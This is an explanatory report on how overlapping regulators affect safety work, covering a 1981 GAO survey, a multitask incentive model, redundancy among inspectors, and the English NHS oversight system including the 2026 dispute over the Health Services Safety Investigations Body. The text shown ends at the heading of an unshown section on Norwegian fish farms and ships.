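# How overlapping regulators affect safety practice in regulated organisations

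## What overlapping regulation is and how it could change safety work

Regulatory overlap occurs when two or more regulators or other oversight bodies oversee the same activity or risk in the same organisation. Regulators have legal power to set or enforce rules, while other oversight bodies only inspect, accredit or advise. Overlap is common in work where an accident could hurt many people or a failure could cost a great deal. Hospitals, nuclear plants, banks and the companies that train the most capable AI models often answer to several authorities, and 126 bodies oversee English hospitals. Each regulator has its own priorities and sanctions, such as a fine, the loss of a licence, prosecution or a published rating.

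Companies that complain about overlapping regulation mostly cite cost and delay. Overlap could also improve or worsen safety. A second regulator may find a danger that the first one missed, but it may also take up the time of employees who would otherwise have found that danger themselves.

### Overlap, duplication, conflict and gaps

An imaginary restaurant kitchen illustrates the main terms. A hygiene inspector and a fire inspector both examine the hood over the stove, one for grease that could drip into the food and the other for grease that could catch fire. This is overlap, and here it does no harm. Duplication is overlap in which an organisation must do or report much the same thing more than once. If the owner must record each cleaning of the hood on separate forms for two offices, the second form adds work but no information. Conflict is overlap in which meeting one regulator's demand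 makes it harder or impossible to meet another's. For example, the hygiene inspector may want the floor washed all evening, while a workplace inspector wants it dry so that the cooks don't slip. A gap is a risk that no regulator acts on, often because each believes that another does. The gas cylinders in the yard could be a gap if the fire inspector and the gas-safety office each leave them to the other.

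The wet floor example comes from the meat industry. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress (now the Government Accountability Office), used it to illustrate conflict between regulations. GAO's *Gains And Shortcomings In Resolving Regulatory Conflicts And Overlaps* (1981) defines conflict strictly, as a situation in which complying with one regulation leaves a company unable to comply with another. It uses "overlap" more narrowly than the sense above, to mean duplicate requirements from separate regulations that have similar aims or target the same industrial process.

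Conflict in the strict sense was very hard to find. GAO asked 50 large companies with headquarters in four states for examples that had hurt them. Forty-two replied, and 11 of those reported no harm from conflict or overlap. The rest supplied 78 examples that GAO accepted, and in none of them did obeying one rule prevent a company from obeying another. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted a plant's floor to be clean and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects workers, wanted it not to be slippery, but the plant could meet both demands, at some extra expense, by installing raised platforms that drain quickly or giving its workers shoes that grip. OSHA had also granted one company a waiver.

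GAO studied 52 of the examples closely and classed 20 as "interacting requirements". In these, a company can satisfy both rules, but it pays more or risks more sanctions than it would under either rule alone. Some involve a trade-off between one group's safety and another's. One company said the steel industry worried that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted sheds over coke ovens to catch gas and particles before they left the plant, and that the sheds would concentrate those fumes around the workers. EPA answered that it had no general requirement for sheds and that ventilation and filtering reduced the danger.

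In a worse case, a drug company rejected a job applicant who had failed a test it had designed to meet an FDA requirement on qualifications. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, ruled that the test was not valid. The company hired the applicant, and FDA later cited it for putting an unqualified person in the post. FDA guessed that the company had designed a bad test. That may be right, but the company understandably felt trapped.

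GAO concluded that conflict and overlap were not a major problem compared with other complaints about regulation. Companies could estimate a yearly cost for 23 of the 52 examples, and no estimate exceeded $1 million. Other surveys had different results. One by the Conference Board, a business research body, had found that overlapping jurisdictions were apparently the most common complaint among 300 executives. GAO's conclusion is also weaker for safety than for cost. Its survey excluded health care and finance, as well as duplicate paperwork, which another part of GAO was studying and where one would expect most duplication. It also asked companies only about their burdens, so it has no data on whether anyone was hurt.

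### Safety work and the safety of work

In one of GAO's cases, from a study of coal production, a mine operator believed that federal and state inspectors wanted different treatments for coal dust underground. The operator spread rock dust before the federal inspector came, which turned the walls white, and watered the walls down to grey before the state inspector came. The US Regulatory Council, a coordinating body, investigated the case. It found that the written requirements did not conflict and that the inspectors were enforcing their own interpretations of them. Either treatment may have helped against the dust, but the operator seems to have switched between them only to satisfy the inspectors.

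That mine illustrates a distinction Rae and Provan (2019) make in *Safety work versus the safety of work*. They use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the prevention of injury itself, which safety work may or may not achieve.

Provan and Rae (2020) told an audience of Australian workplace inspectors, in *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, that the safety of work depends on the environment, people, methods and tools where the work happens. Risk assessments, inductions and injury statistics can affect these only indirectly. A written method statement, for example, makes a difference only if someone reads it, learns something from it and then works differently on site.

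Organisations have reasons to do such work anyway. Rae thought the reason most relevant to regulators was the need to demonstrate safety to others. For example, a firm writes a method statement because an inspector or a main contractor will ask for it. Organisations also want to show themselves that they care, which is how he explained the custom of opening a meeting with a few words about safety. Much of the other work keeps a management system running, in the hope that a working system will eventually improve conditions at the front line.

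Regulators push in the same direction because the safety of work is hard to inspect. It is local and can change from one day to the next, and an inspector cannot wait on a site until it fails. Rae gave the example of a roadside crew repairing water pipes. Even the crew's own company had to ring the supervisor to find out where they were, so no visitor could arrive without warning. Inspectors can read documents at any time, so rules and inspections focus on safety work, even though the safety of work is what everyone cares about.

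Safety work can still serve a purpose. Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work stands in for evidence of the safety of work, which is extremely difficult to measure. They also argue that an organisation that did no safety work could not persuade outsiders to let it operate. Rae told the inspectors that safety work sometimes makes a large difference, but complained that there is very little specific evidence on when it does.

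Safety work can be divided by purpose into compliance work and improvement work. Compliance work is done to meet a rule or to show a regulator that the organisation meets it. Improvement work is done to find and reduce sources of harm, whether or not a rule requires it. An activity can be both, such as a log of near misses that the law requires and that staff use to fix unsafe machines.

There is some evidence that demonstrating safety tends to take priority over physical safety work. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative work, demonstrating safety and the social side of safety, and that their organisations made physical safety work difficult for them. The professionals often could not state an objective for what they were doing. For *Decluttering Safety* (2025), Lim, Lingard and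 colleagues interviewed 18 people from contractors, clients, unions, regulators and other bodies in Australian construction. One contractor described some weeks as 70% administration and 30% "out on the ground". Another described taking four safety staff off a site to deal with administrative demands, and losing their influence on how people there behaved.

Overlapping regulation was only one of the problems that interviewees described. A union representative felt sorry for companies that had to satisfy both Victorian state law and the slightly different requirements of the Federal Safety Commissioner. But the most striking figure, nine audits in 20 days, came from a contractor talking about clients, and several interviewees blamed fear of legal liability or their own companies' habit of adding to documents and never cutting them. The interviews record what people in the industry believe,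 and Lim and colleagues point out that nobody has tested what happens when a firm removes the paperwork its staff consider useless.

### When rewards for compliance crowd out improvement

Whether more regulators mean less improvement work depends on how improvement work competes with the work regulators require, and a model from economics can describe this relationship precisely. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled workers with several tasks, some much easier for an employer to measure than others. They wanted to explain, among other things, why employers pay fixed wages even where good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to incentive pay. Their explanation is that rewarding the measured task can draw effort away from the others, so an employer who cares about all of them may do better to offer no bonus.

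Now put a hospital or a chemical plant in the worker's place and its regulators in the employer's. The organisation chooses an amount of compliance work, e1, which regulators can measure, and an amount of improvement work, e2, which they cannot. Each unit of compliance work is worth b to it, mostly in sanctions avoided. Each unit of improvement work is worth v, in accidents avoided and whatever else it gains from being safe. Effort is costly, and each further unit costs more than the last. A simple form of the organisation's payoff is

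b·e1 + v·e2 − ½(e1² + e2² + 2k·e1·e2)

where k is a number between −1 and 1. If k is positive, doing more of one kind of work makes the other more costly, as it would if the same few engineers had to do both. If k is negative, each makes the other cheaper: the incident log that a regulator requires also tells the engineers where to look.

The organisation does best by adding effort of each kind until one more unit costs exactly what it brings in. For compliance work that point is b = e1 + k·e2, and for improvement work it is v = e2 + k·e1. Solving the pair gives

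e1 = (b − kv)/(1 − k²)

e2 = (v − kb)/(1 − k²)

provided that neither comes out below zero. The second formula is the one to look at. Regulators never observe e2 and attach no reward to it, yet b appears there all the same, multiplied by k.

The effect of having several regulators is included in b. If one regulator's sanctions make a unit of compliance work worth 1, and a second regulator's sanctions add 0.5 for the same work, b rises from 1 to 1.5. The table shows the results when v is 1. All the numbers are invented.

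| k | b | Compliance work (e1) | Improvement work (e2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

With k at 0.5, the second regulator doubles compliance work and halves improvement work. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so anyone who counted the total hours spent on safety would think things were getting better. If further regulators raised b to 2, improvement work would stop. With k at −0.5, the same second regulator increases both kinds of work. The effect on improvement work therefore depends on whether compliance makes it harder or easier.

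Compliance work can also prevent harm, and many rules were written because someone died, so a fall in improvement work does not necessarily make people less safe. Suppose that a unit of compliance work prevents a fraction s of the harm that a unit of improvement work prevents. In the first half of the table, the second regulator adds 0.67 units of compliance work and removes 0.33 units of improvement work, so people end up safer if s is above one half. In general, s must exceed k. A regulator whose rules closely address real dangers can therefore do good even if it crowds out some of an organisation's own improvement work, but one whose rules are mostly about records probably cannot, unless the records are useful.

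A second overseer could also raise v, the value of improvement work to the organisation, by imposing sanctions for actual harm or finding a way to see improvement work directly. If v rises to 1.5 while b stays at 1 and k at 0.5, the earlier result reverses, and improvement work doubles to 1.33 while compliance work falls to 0.33. The number of regulators therefore matters less here than what each can observe and punish.

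The construction interviews suggest that k is positive in practice, at least where one small group of safety staff does everything. An estimate from one company in GAO's survey also suggests a positive k. The company put the share of its engineering resources spent on commenting on proposed regulations and tracking existing requirements at 30 to 40%. An organisation that can afford a separate compliance department may have a k close to zero. k could also be positive because heavy checking that makes staff expect criticism can reduce the reports on which improvement work depends. Provan and Rae described field staff at one company who reported only the incidents they could not hide, because they expected criticism. This evidence consists of anecdotes and self-reports, and the sign of k is likely to differ from one industry to the next.

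### Redundancy, and why overseers may relax

The model leaves out the main argument for overlap, which is that regulators make mistakes. GAO noted in 1981 that broad mandates shared among several agencies are sometimes defended as protection against gaps in coverage. The political scientist Martin Landau had made the general case in 1969, arguing that an organisation made of fallible parts can be more reliable than any of them if the parts back one another up, much as an aircraft carries spare systems. He was responding to administrative reformers, who tended to treat duplication and overlap as waste.

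Suppose an inspector finds 60% of the faults in a plant and misses 40% (all the figures in this passage are invented, like the earlier ones). If a second inspector is equally good and their misses are unrelated to the first one's, a fault escapes only when both miss it, which happens to 16% of faults (40% of 40%). Adding the second inspector therefore cuts the number of missed faults by more than half.

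Scott Sagan, a political scientist who works on nuclear weapons and accidents, replied in 2004 that people who know somebody else is watching may watch less carefully. Suppose each of the two inspectors slackens until each finds only 35% of the faults. Together they then miss 65% of 65%, or about 42%, which is slightly worse than one diligent inspector working alone. The break-even point is about 37%, so each inspector's performance has to fall by well over a third before adding the second one does any net harm. A second overseer therefore makes things worse only if both slacken a lot, but much less slackening is enough to make the gain smaller than the simple calculation suggests.

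The assumption that the inspectors miss different things may be the weaker point. Suppose that 30% of faults never appear in any document and that both inspectors read only documents. Each still finds 60% of all faults by catching six in seven of the documented ones. Together they now miss about 31%, because the second inspector catches most of the documented faults the first missed but none of the undocumented ones. If regulators tend to focus on safety work because they can see it, as Provan and Rae suggest, two regulators may well miss the same faults. A second inspector who talks to the night shift or opens the machine adds much more than one who reads the same documents.

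Redundancy and crowding out can also happen together. The second inspector may catch faults the first missed, while the plant's own engineers, busy preparing for both visits, stop catching faults that neither inspector would have seen. Finding out which effect is larger requires evidence on accidents and on how people spend their time, as well as on the rules.

### What research on overlap has found

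Scholars have written a lot about regulatory overlap but have not arrived at general rules for it. To look for some, the Australian government commissioned *Regulatory overlap* (Robb, Candy and Deane, 2023), a review of 327 English-language academic papers from 2010 to 2021, drawn from seven databases. The papers' subjects ranged from Norwegian fishing law to pharmacy licences in Ghana. Of the 327, 190 described overlap as a problem. The most frequent complaint was uncertainty, in 96 papers; 37 mentioned higher costs and 31 worse results. Only 34 papers described benefits, 25 of them about the United States, and most of the 34 described problems as well. These counts measure what academics choose to write about, which is a poor guide to how often overlap does damage. Most of the papers were about a particular field, such as environmental law or banking, and treated overlap as a side issue.

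Ninety-five papers proposed remedies, which differed widely. Ten recommended more centralisation and five less. Twenty-one proposed controlling some overlap rather than removing it, and 24 recommended better cooperation between departments, which is hard to oppose but gives a regulator little guidance. Only one proposed equivalence, a rule by which meeting one regulator's requirement counts as meeting another's. Robb and colleagues sorted the cases by whether the bodies involved sat at the same level of government, whether someone's action had created the overlap or it had developed over time, and whether the problem lay in the law or in the departments. They had hoped this would link types of overlap to types of solution, but the links were too weak to use. They concluded that the literature offers no clear principles for reducing unnecessary overlap, and left open the possibility that none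 exist.

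## English hospitals: many oversight bodies and the pull toward compliance

The National Health Service (NHS) runs most English hospitals through trusts, public organisations that each manage one or more hospitals or other health services. The trusts' main regulator is the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which registers, inspects and rates care providers and publishes the ratings. It can prosecute a provider or remove its registration, without which the provider cannot lawfully operate. Many other bodies also inspect trusts, ask them for data or tell them how to do their work. If having many overseers shifts effort from improvement to compliance anywhere, it probably does so in these trusts.

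*Patient safety regulation in the NHS* (Oikonomou, Carthey and colleagues, 2019) describes how this system grew without an overall design, often after scandals. A series of scandals led to the first true external oversight body in 1969. The health department still did most of the regulating until the late 1970s, when Conservative governments began to create separate bodies. Failures at the Bristol Royal Infirmary and the Royal Liverpool Children's Hospital damaged public trust in the 1990s, and a Labour government responded with more inspection. One of the bodies it created, founded in 2001, was an early predecessor of the CQC.

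### Counting the overseers

By 2019 even the regulators seemed not to know how many organisations had a say in patient safety. Trusts told Oikonomou and colleagues that they were unsure how many agencies visited them or asked them for information. The researchers set out to make a full list, and they included an organisation if it met all four of these criteria:

- it considers the improvement of patient safety part of its responsibilities
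- it monitors or oversees safety standards or performance in some form
- it makes formal attempts to influence how safely NHS providers work
- it has some legitimacy or external authority for its work on safety

The criteria are deliberately broad. An organisation can meet them without legal powers, and many that met them would not call themselves regulators.

Most of the work was desk research. The researchers began with public lists of the agencies that inspected five trusts (two acute, two community and one mental health) and consulted trusts' compliance staff to complete the lists. They then read the statutory regulators' websites and followed up the partner organisations they found. This produced more than 200 candidates, in addition to the local groups that buy care for patients. Applying the four criteria cut the list to 126.

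Three of the 126 are national bodies, such as the health department, and 18 are statutory regulators, ten for services and eight for professions such as medicine and nursing. Another 104 are organisations that influence trusts in some other way. The last entry groups together all the local commissioners. These were 211 clinical commissioning groups, which then bought most local care, and ten newer partnerships. Counting each commissioner separately would bring the total to 346. But each trust dealt with only a few commissioning groups, and Oikonomou and colleagues say that only a proportion of the 126 may be in contact with any one trust.

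Only five of the organisations could impose sanctions and enforcement measures on a provider: the CQC, NHS Improvement (which then monitored trusts' finances and operations), the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the Health and Safety Executive and the Environment Agency. Some of the others could apply softer pressure. For example, the royal colleges, which are professional bodies for medical specialties, could withdraw approval of a hospital's training, and a few organisations could withdraw accreditation.

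Overlapping functions appeared throughout the results. Most of the overseers investigated serious incidents and complaints or checked the quality of other people's investigations. Separate agencies inspected clinical services, fire safety, the training of junior doctors, sterile services, post-mortems and blood transfusion. Some of this is weak evidence of overlap between regulators. Clinical Pathology Accreditation, which checked laboratories, might visit one hospital several times for different laboratory services. These visits could waste a manager's time, but one body made them all. Two bodies can also perform the same function for different risks. The Environment Agency and the fertility authority both enforce rules on the same hospital, but the first is concerned with its waste and the second with its IVF treatment, so neither repeats the other's work.

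The study counted bodies and functions but did not measure staff time, money or harm to patients, and the researchers learned what each body did mainly from its website. They nevertheless concluded that the system places a "massive burden" on trusts and detracts from their efforts to improve. They relied on earlier work for this, including a 2002 paper by Kieran Walshe, a health policy researcher, who drew on interviews with 47 NHS organisations and noted trusts' concern about the time it took to assemble evidence for review. A count is safer support for their other conclusion, that the true costs and benefits of regulating the NHS had arguably never been properly assessed.

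### How a crowd of overseers might displace improvement work

The same four researchers, Vincent, Oikonomou and colleagues, made a fuller case against the system in *Redesigning safety regulation in the NHS* (2020). They accept that individual regulators can do good, but argue that the system as a whole has five unintended consequences.

The most concrete of the five claims is that trusts have to repackage the same information. Several bodies collect information on consent, infection control, staff training, the handling of medicines and the protection of vulnerable patients, each for a slightly different purpose and in its own format. A trust that has compiled its infection figures for one body must rearrange them for the next. This claim is also the easiest to check, because anyone can compare two forms. Vincent and colleagues report that even cursory inquiries to trusts produced multiple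 examples.

They also object to the variety of approaches. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the regulators of health professions, had pointed out that its nine regulators shared a set of functions but had markedly different laws, standards and methods. A doctor and a nurse on the same ward answer to different regulators, and neither regulator's work connects much with the CQC's inspection of the ward. If a doctor writes a prescription unclearly, a nurse misreads it and the ward has no pharmacist to catch the error, three regulators could each examine one part of the event, but nobody would be responsible for putting the parts together.

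Related to this is unclear responsibility. Agencies with neighbouring remits can leave gaps between them, and Mid Staffordshire, discussed below, is their example.

The argument about a culture of compliance starts from the fact that a hospital has only a few executives and clinical leaders. If they're busy meeting several sets of standards, some of which may conflict, they have less chance of noticing a new danger in their own organisation. Vincent and colleagues think a board can become so absorbed in external standards that displaying compliance takes the place of improvement, and that in bad cases the board ends up denying that there are problems at all. This is the crowding out that the multitask model describes, and the scarce effort here is the time of a few leaders.

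Finally, they argue that regulators weaken one another's influence. A trust that receives a request from one agency is usually dealing with similar but not identical requests from others. It can't redesign its work around each of them, so it falls back on showing that it complies, and the longer-term improvements that both the trust and its regulators would prefer don't happen. If this is right, regulators face a collective action problem. A request from one regulator can be reasonable on its own and still weaken the others' requests, and no regulator gains much by being the first to ask for less.

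The claims about leaders' attention and diluted influence matter most for patients but have the least measurement behind them. Vincent and colleagues based their article on the mapping study, case studies of trusts, a seminar, the literature on regulation and their own experience. They recommended finding out how far inspections and other demands divert resources from improvement, and comparing the number of trust staff who answer regulators with the number whose main job is improving safety. Without such figures, nobody can say whether the culture of compliance is normal in NHS trusts or limited to a few bad ones.

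They proposed a modest first step that avoided another reorganisation. The CQC would bring together a small group of major regulators, each lending one or two people, to align the format and timing of data requests. The group would also look for areas where one regulator could use another's findings instead of inspecting again, a limited form of equivalence. In the longer run they wanted far fewer organisations and a lead regulator, though they doubted that any single body could oversee something as complex as health care.

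### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2008, Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, had at least 400 more deaths than expected. Bangla Mirror's *Risk of patient safety 'bonfire' with Health Bill changes, Lib Dems say* (2026) attributes the figure to the Healthcare Commission, one of three bodies that merged to form the CQC in 2009. The figure compares the hospital's deaths with a statistical prediction, and it doesn't show which patients would have lived with better care. But the failings were serious enough to lead to a public inquiry led by Robert Francis, a barrister, who published his report in 2013.

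The Francis inquiry examined the overseers as well as the hospital. Oikonomou and colleagues call the inquiry a defining moment for a regulatory regime that had failed to detect and respond to early signs of trouble. According to Vincent and colleagues, Francis found that the external agencies' responsibilities were not well defined, which often led to "regulatory gaps" or a failure to follow up warning signs.

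In a gap, nobody is looking for warnings, whereas in a failure to follow up, an agency already has a worrying figure or complaint. That information is useful only if it reaches a body that has the power to act and knows that it is the one expected to. If remits are vague, the agency with the information can assume that someone elsewhere is dealing with it, while the agency with the power may see only part of it or none at all. The result resembles the slackening that Sagan described, but it doesn't require laziness, because it can happen even when each agency does its job properly as it understands it.

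More recent evidence suggests that information is still scattered in this way. Penny Dash, who now chairs NHS England, led the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), which found that patients could give feedback or raise concerns, including concerns about serious harm, with more than 20 organisations. If ten families complain about one ward to ten different offices, each office receives only one complaint and cannot see the pattern. Dash used a borrowed phrase, "the problem of many eyes", to describe the wider difficulty that many bodies watch and none is clearly accountable.

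Vincent and colleagues blame the number of agencies, and contrast health care with aviation, where the Civil Aviation Authority is the dominant regulator and lines of responsibility are clearer. Francis's finding, as they report it, supports the narrower conclusion that nobody had settled who must act. A government can settle that without abolishing any agency. Having fewer agencies would make it easier, but closing one might remove the only people who would have noticed a problem. The aviation comparison is also incomplete, because British accident investigators work in a separate body from the regulator. That separation later became the main issue in the English dispute.

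Dash observed that a major failure usually leads to an inquiry, whose recommendations often create new organisations outside the ordinary management of care. Francis later reviewed how the NHS treats staff who raise concerns, and his recommendation led in 2016 to the National Guardian's Office, which supports a network of about 1,300 "guardians" who take concerns from staff. The number of cases brought to guardians rose from 7,000 in 2017–18 to around 30,000 in 2023–24. In the annual staff survey, the share of NHS employees who felt secure raising concerns about clinical practice rose from 68% in 2015 to 75% in 2021, then fell to 71.5% in 2023. The share confident that their organisation would address a concern barely changed, from 56% to 56.8%. These figures can't isolate the effect of one office, but they suggest that giving staff another place to report a danger is easier than getting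 someone to deal with it.

### When regulation improves care

In *Reimagining healthcare regulation to enable improvement, learning, and safety* (March 2026), Kok, Clark and colleagues accept much of the complaint about compliance but argue that the effect of regulation depends less on the formal content of the rules than on how regulators and hospitals put them into practice. They support this with two cases that went well and two that went badly.

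In the mid-2010s the Dutch Health and Youth Care Inspectorate told hospitals to involve patients and families in investigating serious incidents. Hospitals had been reluctant because they feared blame, lawsuits and damage to their reputations. The inspectorate did not prescribe exactly how to involve them or rank hospitals on the results. Involvement increased, and investigations that had been narrowly technical became more open. In England, after widespread neglect of residents' teeth in care homes, the CQC combined targeted inspections with a national report and work with other organisations in the sector. Oral health improved markedly, including in homes that the CQC had not inspected. The publicity may have influenced those homes too, or something else may have been improving oral health in all of them.

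The unsuccessful cases show how a sensible measure can end up replacing the goal it was meant to serve. The Joint Commission, an independent organisation that accredits American hospitals, wanted to stop doctors from overlooking pain, so it introduced standards that treated pain as a "fifth vital sign", to be assessed routinely like pulse or temperature. The standards contributed to a culture of overprescribing that harmed patients, and the Commission had few ways of finding this out quickly.

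The other case involved bowel surgery. Dutch hospitals' rates of leakage from the join that surgeons make after removing part of the bowel became public. Leaks are dangerous, so the rate was worth tracking. At one hospital it fell because surgeons gave more patients a stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. The hospital looked safer on the indicator, but some patients had a stoma as a result. The inspectorate and a professional society, which met twice a year, recognised the problem and revised the indicator. Professional societies are among the 126 organisations in the English count, and here one helped a regulator discover a flaw in its measure. Counting requests and inspections would not capture this benefit of involving a second body.

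Kok and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of the CQC's impact on providers by Alliance Manchester Business School and the King's Fund, a health think tank. They use it, with other research on external assessment, to argue that a regulator's influence depends heavily on what organisations choose to focus on, how they interpret the regulator's signals and whether the two sides exchange feedback, and not on enforcement alone.

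This reasonably corrects the idea that outside demands always crowd out improvement, since the Dutch requirement on families was both compliance work and improvement work. It answers the complaint about the number of oversight bodies less well. One regulator or accreditor set the requirement in each of the four cases, so the cases don't show what happens when ten do so at once. The authors also selected the cases as illustrations, and three of those authors work for the CQC, the Dutch inspectorate and their Norwegian counterpart. They know directly how inspection works and have some interest in concluding that it can work well.

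### Forty bodies or 126?

The government commissioned Dash's review to find overlaps and gaps among six organisations, including the CQC, and to recommend what should happen to them. She also mapped the wider system, and the Department of Health and Social Care published the result in July 2025. She counted around 40 bodies with a formal role in the quality of care, not including the CQC and the organisations that buy or provide care.

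That is less than a third of the earlier figure, but the difference comes from how organisations were counted, not from the abolition of 80 of them in six years. Both counts include mostly the same organisations at the core of the system but differ in which others they include.

| Type of body | Oikonomou and colleagues (2019) | Dash review (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| National bodies | 3 | 3 |
| Statutory regulators | 18 | 17 |
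| Information and standards | 11 | 6 |
| Royal colleges and faculties | 19 | 19 |
| Improvement, investigation and advice | no separate group | 7 |
| National advisory groups | 21 | 29 |
| Peer review | 13, with quality improvement | "many" |
| Professional associations | 40 | "many" |
| Local commissioners | one entry for 221 | about 200, counted separately |

The older study counts 48 regulators, standards organisations and royal colleges. Dash's equivalent, including the seven bodies for improvement, investigation and advice, is 49, or 48 without the CQC, so her headline figure of "around 40" is loose. Most of the rest of the older study's 126 organisations are advisory groups, peer-review networks and professional associations, which number 74. Dash mentions these too but leaves them out of her headline figure. The categories don't match exactly. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service,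 for instance, is a statutory regulator in one list and a standards organisation in the other. Dash's figure, or the count of five bodies that can impose sanctions, is the better guide to who can compel a trust to do something, while the figure of 126 better indicates how many organisations might send it a recommendation.

Much of Dash's complaint concerned recommendations. The Thirlwall Inquiry into events at the Countess of Chester Hospital had found more than 1,400 on its own subject, from 30 inquiries in England and Wales over 30 years. Inquiries and reviews of maternity care had added over 450 in the last five years. The overwhelming majority came with no data on what they would cost or achieve. Dash heard that the volume confused staff, and reported that it moved clinicians into supervisory posts to check whether other clinicians were following the recommendations.

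Staffing figures are consistent with that account but don't prove it. Between 2013–14 and 2023–24, the number of nurses in acute hospitals, measured in full-time posts, rose by 34% and nurse managers by 79%, while the days patients spent in beds rose by only 3%. The growth in managers would be a large shift toward compliance work if many of them spend their time checking, but nurse managers also organise rotas, train people and deal with emergencies, and hospitals hire for many reasons. Dash wrote only that recommendations had "potentially contributed" to the growth in staffing.

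Dash concluded that the NHS had spent considerable resources on safety for relatively small improvements. One survey recorded whether patients had any of four common harms on a given day: pressure ulcers, falls, blood clots, and urinary infections in patients with a catheter. The share with none of them rose from 93.1% in 2013 to 94.1% in 2017. The same change looks larger when expressed as a fall in the share with at least one, from 6.9% to 5.9%, or about one in seven. Progress later became less consistent. Infections with *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that spreads in hospitals, began rising again, while hip fractures among inpatients and suicides among mental health patients continued to fall. An outside report that Dash cites found that safety had deteriorated on 12 of 22 measures.

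Any of this is hard to attribute to the number of overseers. The pandemic fell in the middle of the period and directly worsened some of the measures, including blood clots, and there is no comparable health service without the new bodies to compare against. NHS England's own safety team was more positive, reporting that safety was improving wherever the national safety strategy had focused work on a particular problem.

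Dash also thought that safety had crowded out other aspects of care. Over the decade, spending per head rose by 32% for acute hospitals and 5% for primary care, but fell by 5% for community care. In 2023–24 only 47% of people with type 1 diabetes and 62% of those with type 2 received the recommended treatment, and diabetes leads to thousands of amputations, strokes and heart attacks each year. This differs from the displacement Vincent and colleagues feared, because it can happen without any empty paperwork. A hospital could do excellent work on preventing falls, and the health service might still have saved more lives by spending the money on controlling blood sugar.

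The newer safety bodies directly cost at least £60 million a year, which is little beside the £2.8 billion the NHS paid for clinical negligence in 2023–24. The argument for consolidation therefore depends mostly on indirect costs, especially staff time. Dash judged these to be considerably higher and called for further work to quantify the costs and benefits of safety requirements, including paperwork and training unrelated to a person's job, such as extensive fire safety training for family doctors. In *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Dr Penny Dash, Chair, NHS England (HB109)*, Dash (2026) told a parliamentary committee that most of the people she had spoken to, especially hospital leaders and members of her advisory board, thought the system needed rationalising. Hospital leaders know better than anyone how many inspectors visit, but because they are the ones being inspected,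 they would probably favour fewer visits even if the visits were useful.

To improve coordination, she proposed that the National Quality Board, which already brought the main national organisations together, keep a list of all recommendations and decide which to prioritise, partly on evidence of cost-effectiveness. This would directly address the 1,400 recommendations, though the Board had existed since 2009 without producing a comprehensive strategy for quality. The rest of her remedy was to abolish or move some of the six organisations, and one of those moves caused a long argument.

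### The dispute over the safety investigator

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) investigates dangers to patients across the NHS and in private health care. Its predecessor, modelled on accident investigators in other industries, began work in 2017, and Parliament gave it stronger powers and a new name from 2023. HSSIB can enter premises, seize material and require people to give evidence. The law bars it from assessing blame or liability and restricts the disclosure of what it gathers, a protection known as "safe space". This is meant to let a nurse admit, for example, that everyone on her ward skips the second check of a drug dose when they're short of staff, without her words appearing in a disciplinary case.

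Dash recommended moving HSSIB's functions into the CQC, where it would continue as a discrete branch, independent of the providers it investigated. This would bring independent functions together in one place. She thought HSSIB had widened its work from specific incidents to more systemic recommendations, and under her proposal it would agree the scope of its investigations with the health department through the National Quality Board. The move had a precedent, since the CQC already housed a unit that investigated about 600 maternity cases a year and was functionally independent of the rest of the organisation.

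The government included the transfer in its Health Bill in May 2026. The bill also proposed to abolish Healthwatch England, which represents patients, and give its responsibilities to local authorities and the boards that commission local care. James, Llewelyn and colleagues report in *Streeting calls on Government to 'face down' powerful interests over NHS data* that, at the bill's second reading, the health secretary, James Murray, said it would streamline the system and make it more effective. His Conservative counterpart, Stuart Andrew, called the loss of the two bodies a "terrible mistake" and said that HSSIB gave staff the confidence to come forward.

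Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) describes a discussion among NHS patient safety managers, whose main worry was that staff would share information less openly with an investigator that belonged to a regulator. The CQC can prosecute a hospital or damage its reputation with a poor rating. Ministers gave assurances that the legal protections would carry over, but the managers doubted that the protections would stay secure in the long term or that staff would continue to trust them. An investigator's legal power to demand answers doesn't fully solve this, because it works only for questions the investigator thinks to ask, and something like a skipped drug check tends to come out because somebody volunteers it.

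The managers also saw a conflict of interest. When Oikonomou and colleagues described HSSIB's predecessor in 2019, they noted that it was deliberately outside the regulatory structure and intended to investigate the regulators themselves. A branch of the CQC would find it awkward to investigate something the CQC had missed. Carl Macrae, one of the four researchers who produced the count of 126 and argued for a simpler system, raised similar concerns about the merger. These positions are compatible, because someone can want fewer bodies requesting the same infection figures and still want to keep the one whose work depends on not being a regulator.

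The merger would also have done little to reduce the burden on trusts. HSSIB had about 44 staff and a budget of £5.6 million, roughly 2% of the CQC's. It did not rate or license hospitals, and the bodies that collect overlapping data on consent, training and infection would have continued to do so. Jeremy Hunt, a former Conservative health secretary, told the BBC, in remarks carried by Bangla Mirror, that the change would not save money and that the CQC did not really want it. Bernard Jenkin, another Conservative MP, defended HSSIB's potential more than its record, arguing that it was still very small and had not had the time or money to make a large impact.

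Neither side based its case on a measurement of how freely staff spoke. Researchers could test the objection by asking midwives and doctors whether they talk differently to investigators from the maternity unit inside the CQC than to HSSIB's. If they don't, the objection is much weaker. Until someone does this, it remains a plausible argument from how people tend to behave around anyone who can punish them.

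The government gave way in October 2026, when the bill had reached the House of Lords. On 22 October it updated the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet to say that the latest proposals preserved HSSIB's current status in legislation. Labour had no majority in the Lords and the Liberal Democrats had promised to fight the bill there, so the government may have changed its position as much because of the votes as because of the merits of the objection. The bill was not yet law in late November. UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) page lists a seventh set of amendments for the Lords committee stage, dated 24 November.

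## Norwegian fish farms and ships: which dangers get attention

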